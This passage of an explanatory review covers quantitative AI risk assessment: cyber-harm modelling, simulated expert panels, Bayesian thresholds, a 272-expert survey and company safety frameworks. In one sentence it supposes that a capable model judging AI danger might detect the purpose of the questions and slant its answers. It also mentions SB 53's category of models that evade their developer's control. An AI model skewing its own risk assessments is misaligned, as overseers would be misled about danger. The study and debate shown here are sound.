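1. **Choose scenarios.** A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The lists in the paper allow 560 combinations, so the assessors drop implausible ones and keep a few that represent the rest. Here they keep one.
2. **Break the scenario into parameters.** These are the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
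3. **Set a baseline without AI.** The assessors use past attack rates and case studies, and a specialist reviews the figures.
4. **Choose indicators of what AI can do.** These are mostly benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The assessors rank the tasks by difficulty.
5. **Estimate the change due to AI.** For each parameter, experts answer a question such as "If this were the hardest task an AI model could solve, how often would an attack succeed?"
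6. **Combine the uncertainties.** A computer draws values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and calculates the harm each time.

In step 2, the assessors must decide how finely to divide an attack into stages. Narrow stages are easier for experts to estimate and easier to match with a benchmark. But if each expert imagines a different way of carrying out the attack, their combined estimate may describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

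The researchers tested the review in step 3 by giving a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities, including three they had falsified along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it is easier to spot a wrong probability than to supply the right one, and the test involved only one reviewer.

Step 5 has the least evidence, because no data directly link a benchmark score to the success of real attacks. In a form of the Delphi method, the experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again. For each parameter, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range.

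### From $20 million to $57.6 million

With invented figures, the hospital scenario looks like this:

| | Groups | Attempts per group per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 5 | 2% | $2 million | $20 million |
| With AI | 120 | 8 | 3% | $2 million | $57.6 million |

No single input doubles, but together they almost triple the harm (1.2 × 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.88). The experts are unsure about all the figures with AI, so they also give ranges. The last column shows what happens when one input moves across its range and the others stay at their best guesses:

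| Input | Best guess | Range | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 120 | 100 to 150 | $48 million to $72 million |
| Attempts | 8 | 5 to 12 | $36 million to $86.4 million |
| Chance of success | 3% | 1% to 6% | $19.2 million to $115.2 million |
| Damage | $2 million | $1 million to $5 million | $28.8 million to $144 million |

More research on the number of groups would hardly narrow the estimate, but better data on damage would narrow it a lot. The estimated harm would be $5 million, less than without AI, if all four inputs were at their lowest, and $540 million if all were at their highest.

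Such extremes rarely coincide in the simulation, which needs a probability curve for each input. For quantities such as the number of groups, the researchers use a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If all four inputs follow this curve and vary independently, the average harm is about $73 million, and roughly nine in ten results fall between $30 million and $140 million. The average is above $57.6 million because every range extends further above the best guess than below it.

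In reality, the inputs may be correlated. If AI makes attacks succeed more often, more groups will probably try, so high values will occur together more often than the simulation assumes. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure this link. However, they draw all the inputs in a single run from the same expert to avoid combining one expert's belief in many clumsy attacks with another's belief in a few skilful ones.

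The range also describes uncertainty about the average year, not how bad one year could get. The researchers would want a separate model for a single attack that could shut down every hospital in a region, because their method probably underestimates risks dominated by rare disasters.

### Nine scenarios and two benchmarks

The companion study applies the method to real data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios:

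| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Amateurs | Email fraud against businesses |
| Individuals or very small criminal groups | Data theft and extortion; selling access to companies' networks |
| Organised criminals | Flooding a company's online services with traffic; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| Highly capable institutions, including state-backed groups | Disruption of small infrastructure; disruption of large infrastructure |
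| The most capable states | Espionage |

The baseline for ransomware against small companies is 10 groups that each make 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per successful attack. This comes to roughly $102 million a year. The damage figure combines recovery costs of $650,000 with an average ransom of $165,000, assuming 30% of victims pay about $550,000 each. As a check, the researchers scaled their figures up to all such criminals and got about $600 million a year in ransom payments, compared with a published worldwide estimate of $813 million for 2024.

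The estimate is fairly close, but its inputs are unreliable. Published averages for a ransom payment ranged from $106,000 to $3.9 million, partly because the surveys covered different years and companies of different sizes. Criminals seldom publicize failed attacks, and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations.

To represent AI's abilities, the researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 tasks based on real software flaws. They estimated harm for the best performance they had on record in October 2025, when leading models could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, and for a model that could solve everything in both. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the estimate for the stronger model may now be more relevant.

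Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), although several scenarios depend on it. The researchers also assumed that no safeguards would limit what attackers could do with the AI model. In the hospital example, if attackers had only a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, expected harm would be $38.8 million, halfway between the two totals.

### Where AI seemed to reduce harm

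At the October 2025 level, AI increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur email fraud. In some scenarios it mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it made attacks more successful or more costly. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, expected harm fell. One explanation offered was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall came from the ranges of the estimates. Suppose the baseline damage has a best guess of $2 million and a range from $1 million to $11 million. By the formula above, its average is $3.3 million. If the estimate with AI keeps the same best guess but has a range of only $1 million to $3 million, the average drops to $2 million, and harm appears to fall by 40%.

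Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they argue that publishing the figures helps experts see exactly where they disagree. This is an advantage over a company's statement that its model gives attackers no "significant" help, because such a statement is hard to prove wrong.

### Language models as simulated experts

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates, twice. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented experts with different backgrounds. The finding that AI increases harm in most scenarios is therefore based largely on an AI model's opinions.

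The case for this is mainly practical. A single scenario can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, few people know both AI and cybersecurity well, and the nine scenarios need thousands of estimates. Humans also make mistakes. One expert in the study gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts who disagreed with the group were not always less certain, as the correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8.

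Some evidence suggests that simulated experts can do some of the work of human experts. In the ransomware scenario, their probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. In separate tests, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts responded sensibly when the attackers or defenders became stronger, and that their answers were close to those of one of two human groups.

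The simulated experts did much worse on quantities such as the number of attackers, where their estimates were up to 70% below the human ones. In the hospital example, an estimate of attempts 70% too low would cut the estimated harm with AI from $57.6 million to $17.3 million, so AI would seem to make hospitals safer. In the study, the human and simulated estimates of the increase in total harm could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI model, which makes little sense when the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

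Even if a model's forecasts matched those of human experts, both could be wrong. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues also worry that using AI systems to judge the danger of similar AI systems would be circular. A capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Policymakers may also trust human experts more, even if the model forecasts just as well.

Simulated experts seem most useful for writing first drafts and finding the parameters that deserve human attention. One specialist reviewed all of the model's estimates for implausible values, but seeing a finished number may bias a reviewer towards it. Safety decisions shouldn't depend on the simulated quantities until somebody has tested them against real outcomes.

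### Asking whether a threshold has been crossed

A regulator may care less about the exact dollar figure than about whether an AI model is too dangerous to release. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from that question and finds that most companies' cyber thresholds are yes-or-no capability tests with vague wording such as "meaningful" help. A few contain numbers. For example, the developer Magic refers to a tenfold fall in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI once proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity but later dropped it.

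Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability of crossing a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each box represents an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the chances of another. Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but mostly to add up the harm from one kind of attack. Jackson and colleagues want a network that covers defences as well as attacks, and that assessors can update as evidence arrives.

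Suppose a regulator will demand extra safeguards if there is more than a 20% chance that an AI model would cause hospitals' losses from email scams to double within a year. The invented network has two causes, the model's skill at writing scam emails and the state of the hospitals' email filters:

| Chance that losses double | Filters up to date | Filters out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes expert-level scams | 20% | 60% |
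| Model does not | 5% | 10% |

At first, assessors think there is a 30% chance that the model writes at expert level and an 80% chance that the filters are up to date. Weighting the four cells by these chances gives a 13% chance that losses double, below the threshold. The model then passes a test that expert-level models pass 90% of the time and weaker ones 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it writes at expert level rises from 30% to 79%, and the chance that losses double rises to 23%, so the regulator demands safeguards. If the hospitals then update all their filters, the chance that losses double drops to 17%. A threshold based only on capability would not reflect this improvement, because the model is as skilled as before.

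The network can also combine opinions with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a small set of past cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. An estimate of 30% might count as an event occurring in 3 out of 10 cases. If assessors then find that the event occurred in 20 out of 40 real cases, the combined estimate is 23 out of 50, or 46%.

Networks become hard to fill in as they grow. A box with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities, few of which would be based on good data. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't easily represent a contest in which hospitals improve their filters, criminals change their emails and hospitals respond again. Somebody still has to choose the 20% threshold, because Jackson and colleagues deliberately don't propose a definitive one. Their method would help regulators apply a common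 threshold once it's chosen.

### Several models instead of one

Jackson and colleagues compared the two approaches in a paper based on their workshop with 22 experts. They found no consensus on which structure suits which AI risk. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks all have supporters, and two teams that modelled the same scenario with different structures would have trouble comparing their answers.

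Some participants doubted that more detail would help. A model with five parameters has 10 pairs that might be linked, and one with ten parameters has 45. Ignoring the links distorts the result, but estimating them all requires more guesses. Most models also treat the behavior of attackers and defenders as fixed, although both keep adapting.

If current estimates are only lower bounds, they can show that total harm exceeds a limit but not that it falls within one. Suppose a government sets a limit of $500 million a year. If nine scenarios with reliable estimates add up to $600 million, the total exceeds the limit, whatever the assessors left out. If the nine add up to $400 million, the government can't conclude that the total is within the limit, because a tenth scenario might cost another $200 million.

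Participants increasingly expected the field to need several models, partly because a model designed to show whether a threshold has been crossed may be poor at identifying the best safeguard. Comparing models with different assumptions also shows which assumptions matter. Suppose one team estimates the harm to hospitals at $60 million and another at $300 million, but both find that better filters would prevent more of it than staff training. The hospitals can choose the filters without settling the total, but a regulator with a limit of $100 million has to resolve the disagreement because the estimates fall on either side of that limit.

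Differing estimates can be averaged. Weather forecasters do this successfully by giving more weight to models that have predicted well. The two hospital estimates average $180 million with equal weights, or $108 million if the lower one gets 80% of the weight. Forecasters can check their predictions every day, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-enabled catastrophes, so the weights would be another expert judgment. Two models might also agree only because both rely on the same misleading benchmark.

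Assessors can test a single step of a model with an uplift study, in which some novices attempt a task with AI and others without it. They can then compare the results with the model's prediction for that step. Murray and colleagues plan to register such predictions in advance. One of their models also predicts that ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice, once AI solves all of BountyBench. If no rise appeared, that would count against the model, but a rise would be harder to interpret because AI, criminals' habits and companies' defences are all changing at once.

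### Discrimination and loss of trust

The six-step method offers a common process for assessing cyberattack risk and a common scale, dollars per year. The researchers think it could also work for biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. They do not claim this for bias or effects on the labour market, which the workshop paper also leaves out.

Parts of the method would transfer easily to the hospital triage system that makes second-language patients wait longer. If 10,000 patients a year each wait 20 minutes longer, the total is about 3,300 extra hours, which the hospital can measure from its own records. The data could well be better than for ransomware, where modelers have to guess the number of attackers.

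The baseline is a bigger problem, because Murray and colleagues focus on the harm that AI adds. If the hospital's receptionists had already made the same patients wait 20 minutes longer, the added harm would be zero, but the wait could still be unlawful discrimination. Assessors would have to report the total harm as well as the added harm.

Even within cybersecurity, measuring harm in dollars leaves out a lot. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attacks can cause psychological and physical harm, but for simplicity they count only economic damage. One of the real cases behind their data-theft scenario is the breach at Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, after which a hacker blackmailed patients. The cost of repairing the computers is a poor measure of what those patients lost.

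Loss of trust fits the method least well. In both infrastructure scenarios, the attackers want to damage public confidence as well as cut off the power, but the model includes only the economic loss. Trust can also decline without any attack, through many small disappointments, and the decline can reinforce itself. Patients who distrust a triage system may leave out symptoms, which makes its advice worse and gives them more reason to distrust it. A hospital could track trust with regular patient surveys, but there is no agreed way to add a ten-point fall in a survey to $57.6 million.

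## A survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks

Murray and colleagues had no way to add a loss of public trust to a loss in dollars. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get around this problem by defining five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm, including deaths and damage to democracy. They then asked 272 experts how likely each of the 24 groups of risks in the MIT classification was to reach each level by 2030.

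### The panel and its three rounds

The researchers, mostly from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor. Reading the reasons can clear up disagreements caused by misunderstanding a question, but should leave real disagreements in place.

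Panellists needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The researchers invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest came through a public form and professional networks. The panel covered 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry about AI more than their colleagues.

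Panellists gave their first answers in September 2025. In October they saw how everyone's answers were spread, read anonymous comments and could revise their answers. They did the same in November, this time with AI-written summaries of the comments as well. In total, 214 people finished all three rounds. Some changed their minds, including one who raised the scores for competition between AI developers after reading others' comments and thinking about what could happen if companies cut corners on safety.

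The panel included AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists, but the paper doesn't compare results by discipline, so it doesn't show whether these groups judge harm differently. Its breakdown of the panel covers region, employer, gender and areas of risk expertise instead.

### Ten kinds of harm, five levels

For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among the five levels. Suppose someone gives 5 points to negligible harm, 10 to minor, 35 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. That person sees a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the average severity is:

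(5 × 1 + 10 × 2 + 35 × 3 + 30 × 4 + 20 × 5) ÷ 100 = 3.5

The rubric for four of the ten kinds of harm, in shortened form, looks like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Noticeable bias at most | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Election interference |
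| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global democratic collapse |

The other six columns cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, human and civil rights, and privacy. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, panellists had to use the highest level that applied, according to the results dashboard of MIT FutureTech, the laboratory where several of the researchers work.

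Wisakanto and colleagues' severity table had no row for rights, but this rubric covers the harm to the hospital's second-language patients, who wait longer for triage. An engineer might call the longer wait noticeable bias, which rates as negligible, while a lawyer might call it systemic discrimination, which rates as minor. If the wait kills one patient, the harm rates as substantial regardless of the discrimination.

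Panellists rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations take no extra measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make realistic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid anchoring panellists on a particular budget, but they admit that panellists may have imagined different policies.

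### Eighteen risks at 10% or more

Under business as usual, the average estimate for a catastrophe within five years was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
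| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

Five risks stayed above 10% with mitigations: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The researchers use 10% only as a reference level, but they add that a risk that high would be intolerable under many risk frameworks.

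The interval for dangerous capabilities shows roughly how much the average might have differed if the researchers had surveyed a different group of similar experts. It doesn't show where the true probability lies, because experts as a whole could overestimate or underestimate it. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top few risks is not very informative.

An average can hide a split panel. If nine experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and the tenth puts it at 60%, the average is 10.5%, which is above the reference level even though nine of the ten estimates are well below it. This matters here because the panellists disagreed most about how many points to give catastrophe. Average severity has a similar problem. A risk scores 3 whether all 100 points are on "substantial" or 50 are on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic".

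The 18 risks also overlap. Suppose a company racing a competitor releases a model without proper tests, and criminals use it to shut down a power grid. That disaster could count under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's article *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

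Because of this overlap, nobody can calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from the published figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the overall chance would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if they were independent, but 10% if they all described the same disaster. The researchers didn't ask for an overall figure, but a press release from the University of Queensland (2026) reported that the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. That figure is safe as a minimum, but readers could mistake it for an estimate of the total.

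Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) went further and put the odds at one in five that AI would either acquire dangerous capabilities for weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". In the survey, those capabilities are a hazard, and 21.5% is the estimated chance that they lead to catastrophic harm. A $120 billion loss that injured nobody would count as catastrophic, and the survey has no separate figure for deaths.

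### Problems with the scale

The rubric has no level for losses between $10 billion, where the severe level ends, and $100 billion, where the catastrophic level starts. The column for property damage has the same gap. The researchers first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it after six experts tested the survey, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They decided that adding a sixth level to fill the gap would make the survey too demanding. One panellist asked which level to choose for a loss in the gap.

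It's also unclear whether smaller losses can add up to a catastrophe. In a supplement that prints many of the panellists' comments, some panellists discussing cyberattacks, fraud and false information treat $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because that makes $100 billion over five years. Others may have pictured a single disaster. Adding up losses makes the $100 billion threshold much easier to reach. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Five years at that rate would pass $100 billion, though AI is involved in only some of these crimes.

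The panellist who asked about the gap also objected that the rubric ignores benefits. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion in lost wages would count as a catastrophe, the same rating as a million deaths, even if society as a whole were flourishing.

That comparison implies $100,000 per death. The ratio is about $1 million per casualty at the "substantial" level, and mostly $10 million per death in Wisakanto and colleagues' table. Anyone who compares risks by their level relies on these figures, although nobody proposed them as the price of a life.

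Political harm is even harder to compare with other harms. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. At the lower end of the scale, election interference counts as minor, alongside a loss of $10,000. They argue that getting the anchors right would take a separate Delphi study. Until then, the panellists share labels but haven't agreed that the harms under each label are equally bad.

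It was also unclear what baseline to measure harm against, because the survey didn't specify one. One panellist described a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some patients look healthier than they are, so they miss out on transplants and may die. A blood test would be more accurate, but many of these patients might not have insurance that covers it. The number of deaths attributed to the formula depends on whether it is compared with the blood test or with no test.

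### Overreliance and AI welfare

Panellists rated severity only for risks they said they knew well, so 163 people rated lack of transparency and 34 rated environmental harm. With mitigations, environmental harm and weapons both come out at 12%, but largely different people rated each. If environmental specialists are more pessimistic than weapons specialists, the equal figures are little evidence that the two risks are equally severe.

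All respondents were asked which three risks concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Overreliance on AI came 8th, although it ranked 20th by severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have picked prominent risks outside their own field, or that they care about something the rubric leaves out. The comments partly support the second explanation. One panellist chose overreliance because it grows unnoticed, reinforces itself and is very hard to undo. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method treats reversibility as part of severity for every harm, but this rubric mentions it only for environmental damage. The rubric also has no column for losing the ability to think for oneself. Somebody could test the first explanation by checking in the study's public data whether the 111 people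 who know overreliance well chose it more or less often than the others.

Risks to the welfare of AI systems fitted the rubric worst, because none of its columns covers harm to an AI. The researchers told panellists to adapt the human rights column, which many found difficult. Some weren't sure whether they were rating harm to AI systems or to people. The five-level scale also couldn't express the view of one panellist, who was more than 99.999% sure that there was no risk, but thought that otherwise the suffering could be many times worse than all factory farming ever.

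The researchers left AI welfare out of their charts and warned readers not to take its low rating as a sign that it is unimportant. They still included it in their claim that all 24 risks have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

### Where the panel reached consensus

The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is an average, not an agreed figure, because the study's consensus rule doesn't apply to severity. The rule applies to panellists' ratings, from 1 to 5, of how vulnerable different groups and industries are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Panellists reached consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and enough answers matched the median exactly. The share required to match is more than 60% in the main text but more than 50% in the supplement.

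The experts' median vulnerability ratings for AI users and the public were 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Their responsibility ratings were equally high for developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable industries.

For the vulnerability of groups, 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. Part of this difference may come from the consensus rule. A median of 5 means that about half the panel answered 5, which nearly meets the condition about choosing the median. The 90% condition is harder to meet at a median of 5, because only answers of 4 and 5 are within one point of it, while answers of 2, 3 and 4 are within one point of 3.

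The panellists also understood responsibility differently. The researchers' definition combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm. One panellist rated governments "minimally responsible" for AI fraud, arguing that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Others gave governments the highest responsibility rating because protecting the public is their job. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle most disagreements about who is vulnerable, but that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values.

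### Other forecasts and what they count

Other groups have asked similar questions with different definitions of a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. It asked about major harm from AI in May and June 2026. An older question on a forecasting website, Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, sets a much lower bar. The estimates, from the lowest bar for financial loss to the highest bar for deaths, are:

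| Source | What counts | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, January 2025 | AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or the top level of any other column | 2030 | 21.5% |
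| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of the world's population dead within five years | 2030 | 1% |
| The same, if AI progress is slow | The same | 2030 | 0.08% |

Much of the spread comes from the definitions. A disaster that killed two million people would count as a catastrophe under Saeri and colleagues' definition but would fall far short of killing 10% of humanity. They make the same point about earlier forecasting tournaments, where estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. One of those tournaments set the threshold at about 800 million deaths.

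How a harm is defined can also change how much people disagree about its likelihood. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, 22 forecasters and experts discussed why they disagreed about AI. The worried and sceptical groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. For a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the worried group's median estimate was 40% and the sceptical group's was 30%.

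Definitions don't fully explain the difference between the estimates, though. The experts who gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by 2050 also gave a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031, apparently assuming that it happens at all. These figures imply about a 15% chance by 2031, which is lower than Saeri and colleagues' 21.5% for a single group of risks, even though fifty deaths would be enough to count as a major harm event.

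There are several possible reasons. Saeri and colleagues also count political and other intangible harms, and some of their panellists added up losses over the years. They report averages, which a few very worried people can raise, while the institute reports medians. Their panellists may also be more pessimistic. Past research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. In the 2026 survey, however, superforecasters put the chance of the 50-death event at 70%, above the experts' 62%.

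Saeri and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose test, since 2% and 20% would count as consistent. They also didn't specify how fast AI would improve. In the institute's survey, varying the assumed speed alone changed the estimate for 2030 more than tenfold.

Answers to carefully worded questions can still be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a blogger called titotal criticised how it had presented one of its early questions, which involved predicting other people's judgments.

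The institute measured political harm with a published index that classifies countries as democratic or authoritarian. Its median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Anyone can later check whether that happened, which would be harder for "global democratic collapse". But the index doesn't help in deciding how many deaths or dollars the loss of two democracies should equal.

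## Company risk reports and outside reviews

The 272 experts rated AI as a whole, but companies that build frontier models have to assess particular models. Many describe their approach in a frontier safety framework, a policy on how the company will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025). Anthropic also publishes risk reports on the models it has built. The EU and California have written safety frameworks into their rules, though companies still choose most of the method.

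### The EU code and the "state of the art"

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Those that sign its safety and security chapter write a framework. For each model, they identify and analyse the systemic risks, decide whether those risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

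Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A model weakness that makes some patients wait longer than others would hardly count as systemic if it affected one hospital, but it might if thousands of hospitals relied on the model.

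For each risk, the provider models how the AI could lead to harm, then estimates how probable and how severe that harm would be. The Code requires methods that are at least "state of the art" for both steps but doesn't say which methods qualify. The estimate can be a single word such as "moderate", a cell in a risk matrix, or ranges for the probability and for the harm in euros. One company could run thousands of simulations, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks, while another spent an afternoon filling in a risk matrix. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the second company's method was good enough, without a written definition of "state of the art" to judge it by.

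A practical reason to leave "state of the art" open is that methods are changing quickly, and a code that named the best one of July 2025 might have locked companies into it. But the term is a useful instruction only if specialists broadly agree on which methods are best, and Jackson and colleagues found no such agreement about risk models at their workshop.

A research group at the University of Oxford addressed this question in an April 2026 paper, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*. For a related project, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers*, the group brought together people from government, industry, universities and civil society to lay the foundation for a "gold standard" for sorting advanced AI into levels of risk. The group says a complete standard will take further work.

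### What counts as catastrophic in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part in it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

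The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes from a single incident. The first is death or serious injury for more than 50 people, and the second is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
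- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This definition leaves out a lot of harm. If a triage model misread symptoms and 60 patients died, the deaths would not count, because misdiagnosis isn't on the list. A million small scams that cost the public $20 billion would not count either, since no single incident would be large enough. Mass unemployment is also excluded, because lost wages are not property damage.

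For the harms it does cover, SB 53 sets the same severity threshold for every large developer, but it sets no threshold for likelihood. One company might therefore consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of an incident that severe "material" while another might not.

A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. This could reward vagueness, because a promise to keep risk "acceptable" is much harder for the state to check than a promise to keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000.

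Companies can also keep separate documents for legal compliance and for their own use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists criticisms of Anthropic by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin said the company had added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. He also said it had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

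### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which also produced the cyberattack models, scored all twelve frameworks to find out what each one commits its company to. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a percentage score, the passages it rested on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. They then weighted the criteria to get an overall score.

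Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. For example, if there were only two criteria of equal weight, and one company scored 60% and 0% while another scored 0% and 60%, each would average 30% but the ceiling would be 60%.

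| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but this would help less with analysis, where even the industry's best commitments combined score only 39%. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing frontier AI risk may still need to be invented.

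Their ideal framework starts with a risk tolerance, stated as a probability and a severity. The company then turns it into pairs of measurable conditions. For example, if a model solves a set share of hacking tasks, the company must either show that its safeguards block a set share of attacks or pause. Every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has yet identified.

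These scores measure written commitments, and a company could do more or less than it promises. The researchers acknowledge this, as well as the subjective judgment in their scoring. They also took their benchmark from a framework by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, so a company that prefers a different approach to risk would score badly for that reason alone. But the finding about tolerances doesn't depend much on the weights, because changing them can't supply a measurable limit that a framework lacks.

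### How much of the field OpenAI's framework covers

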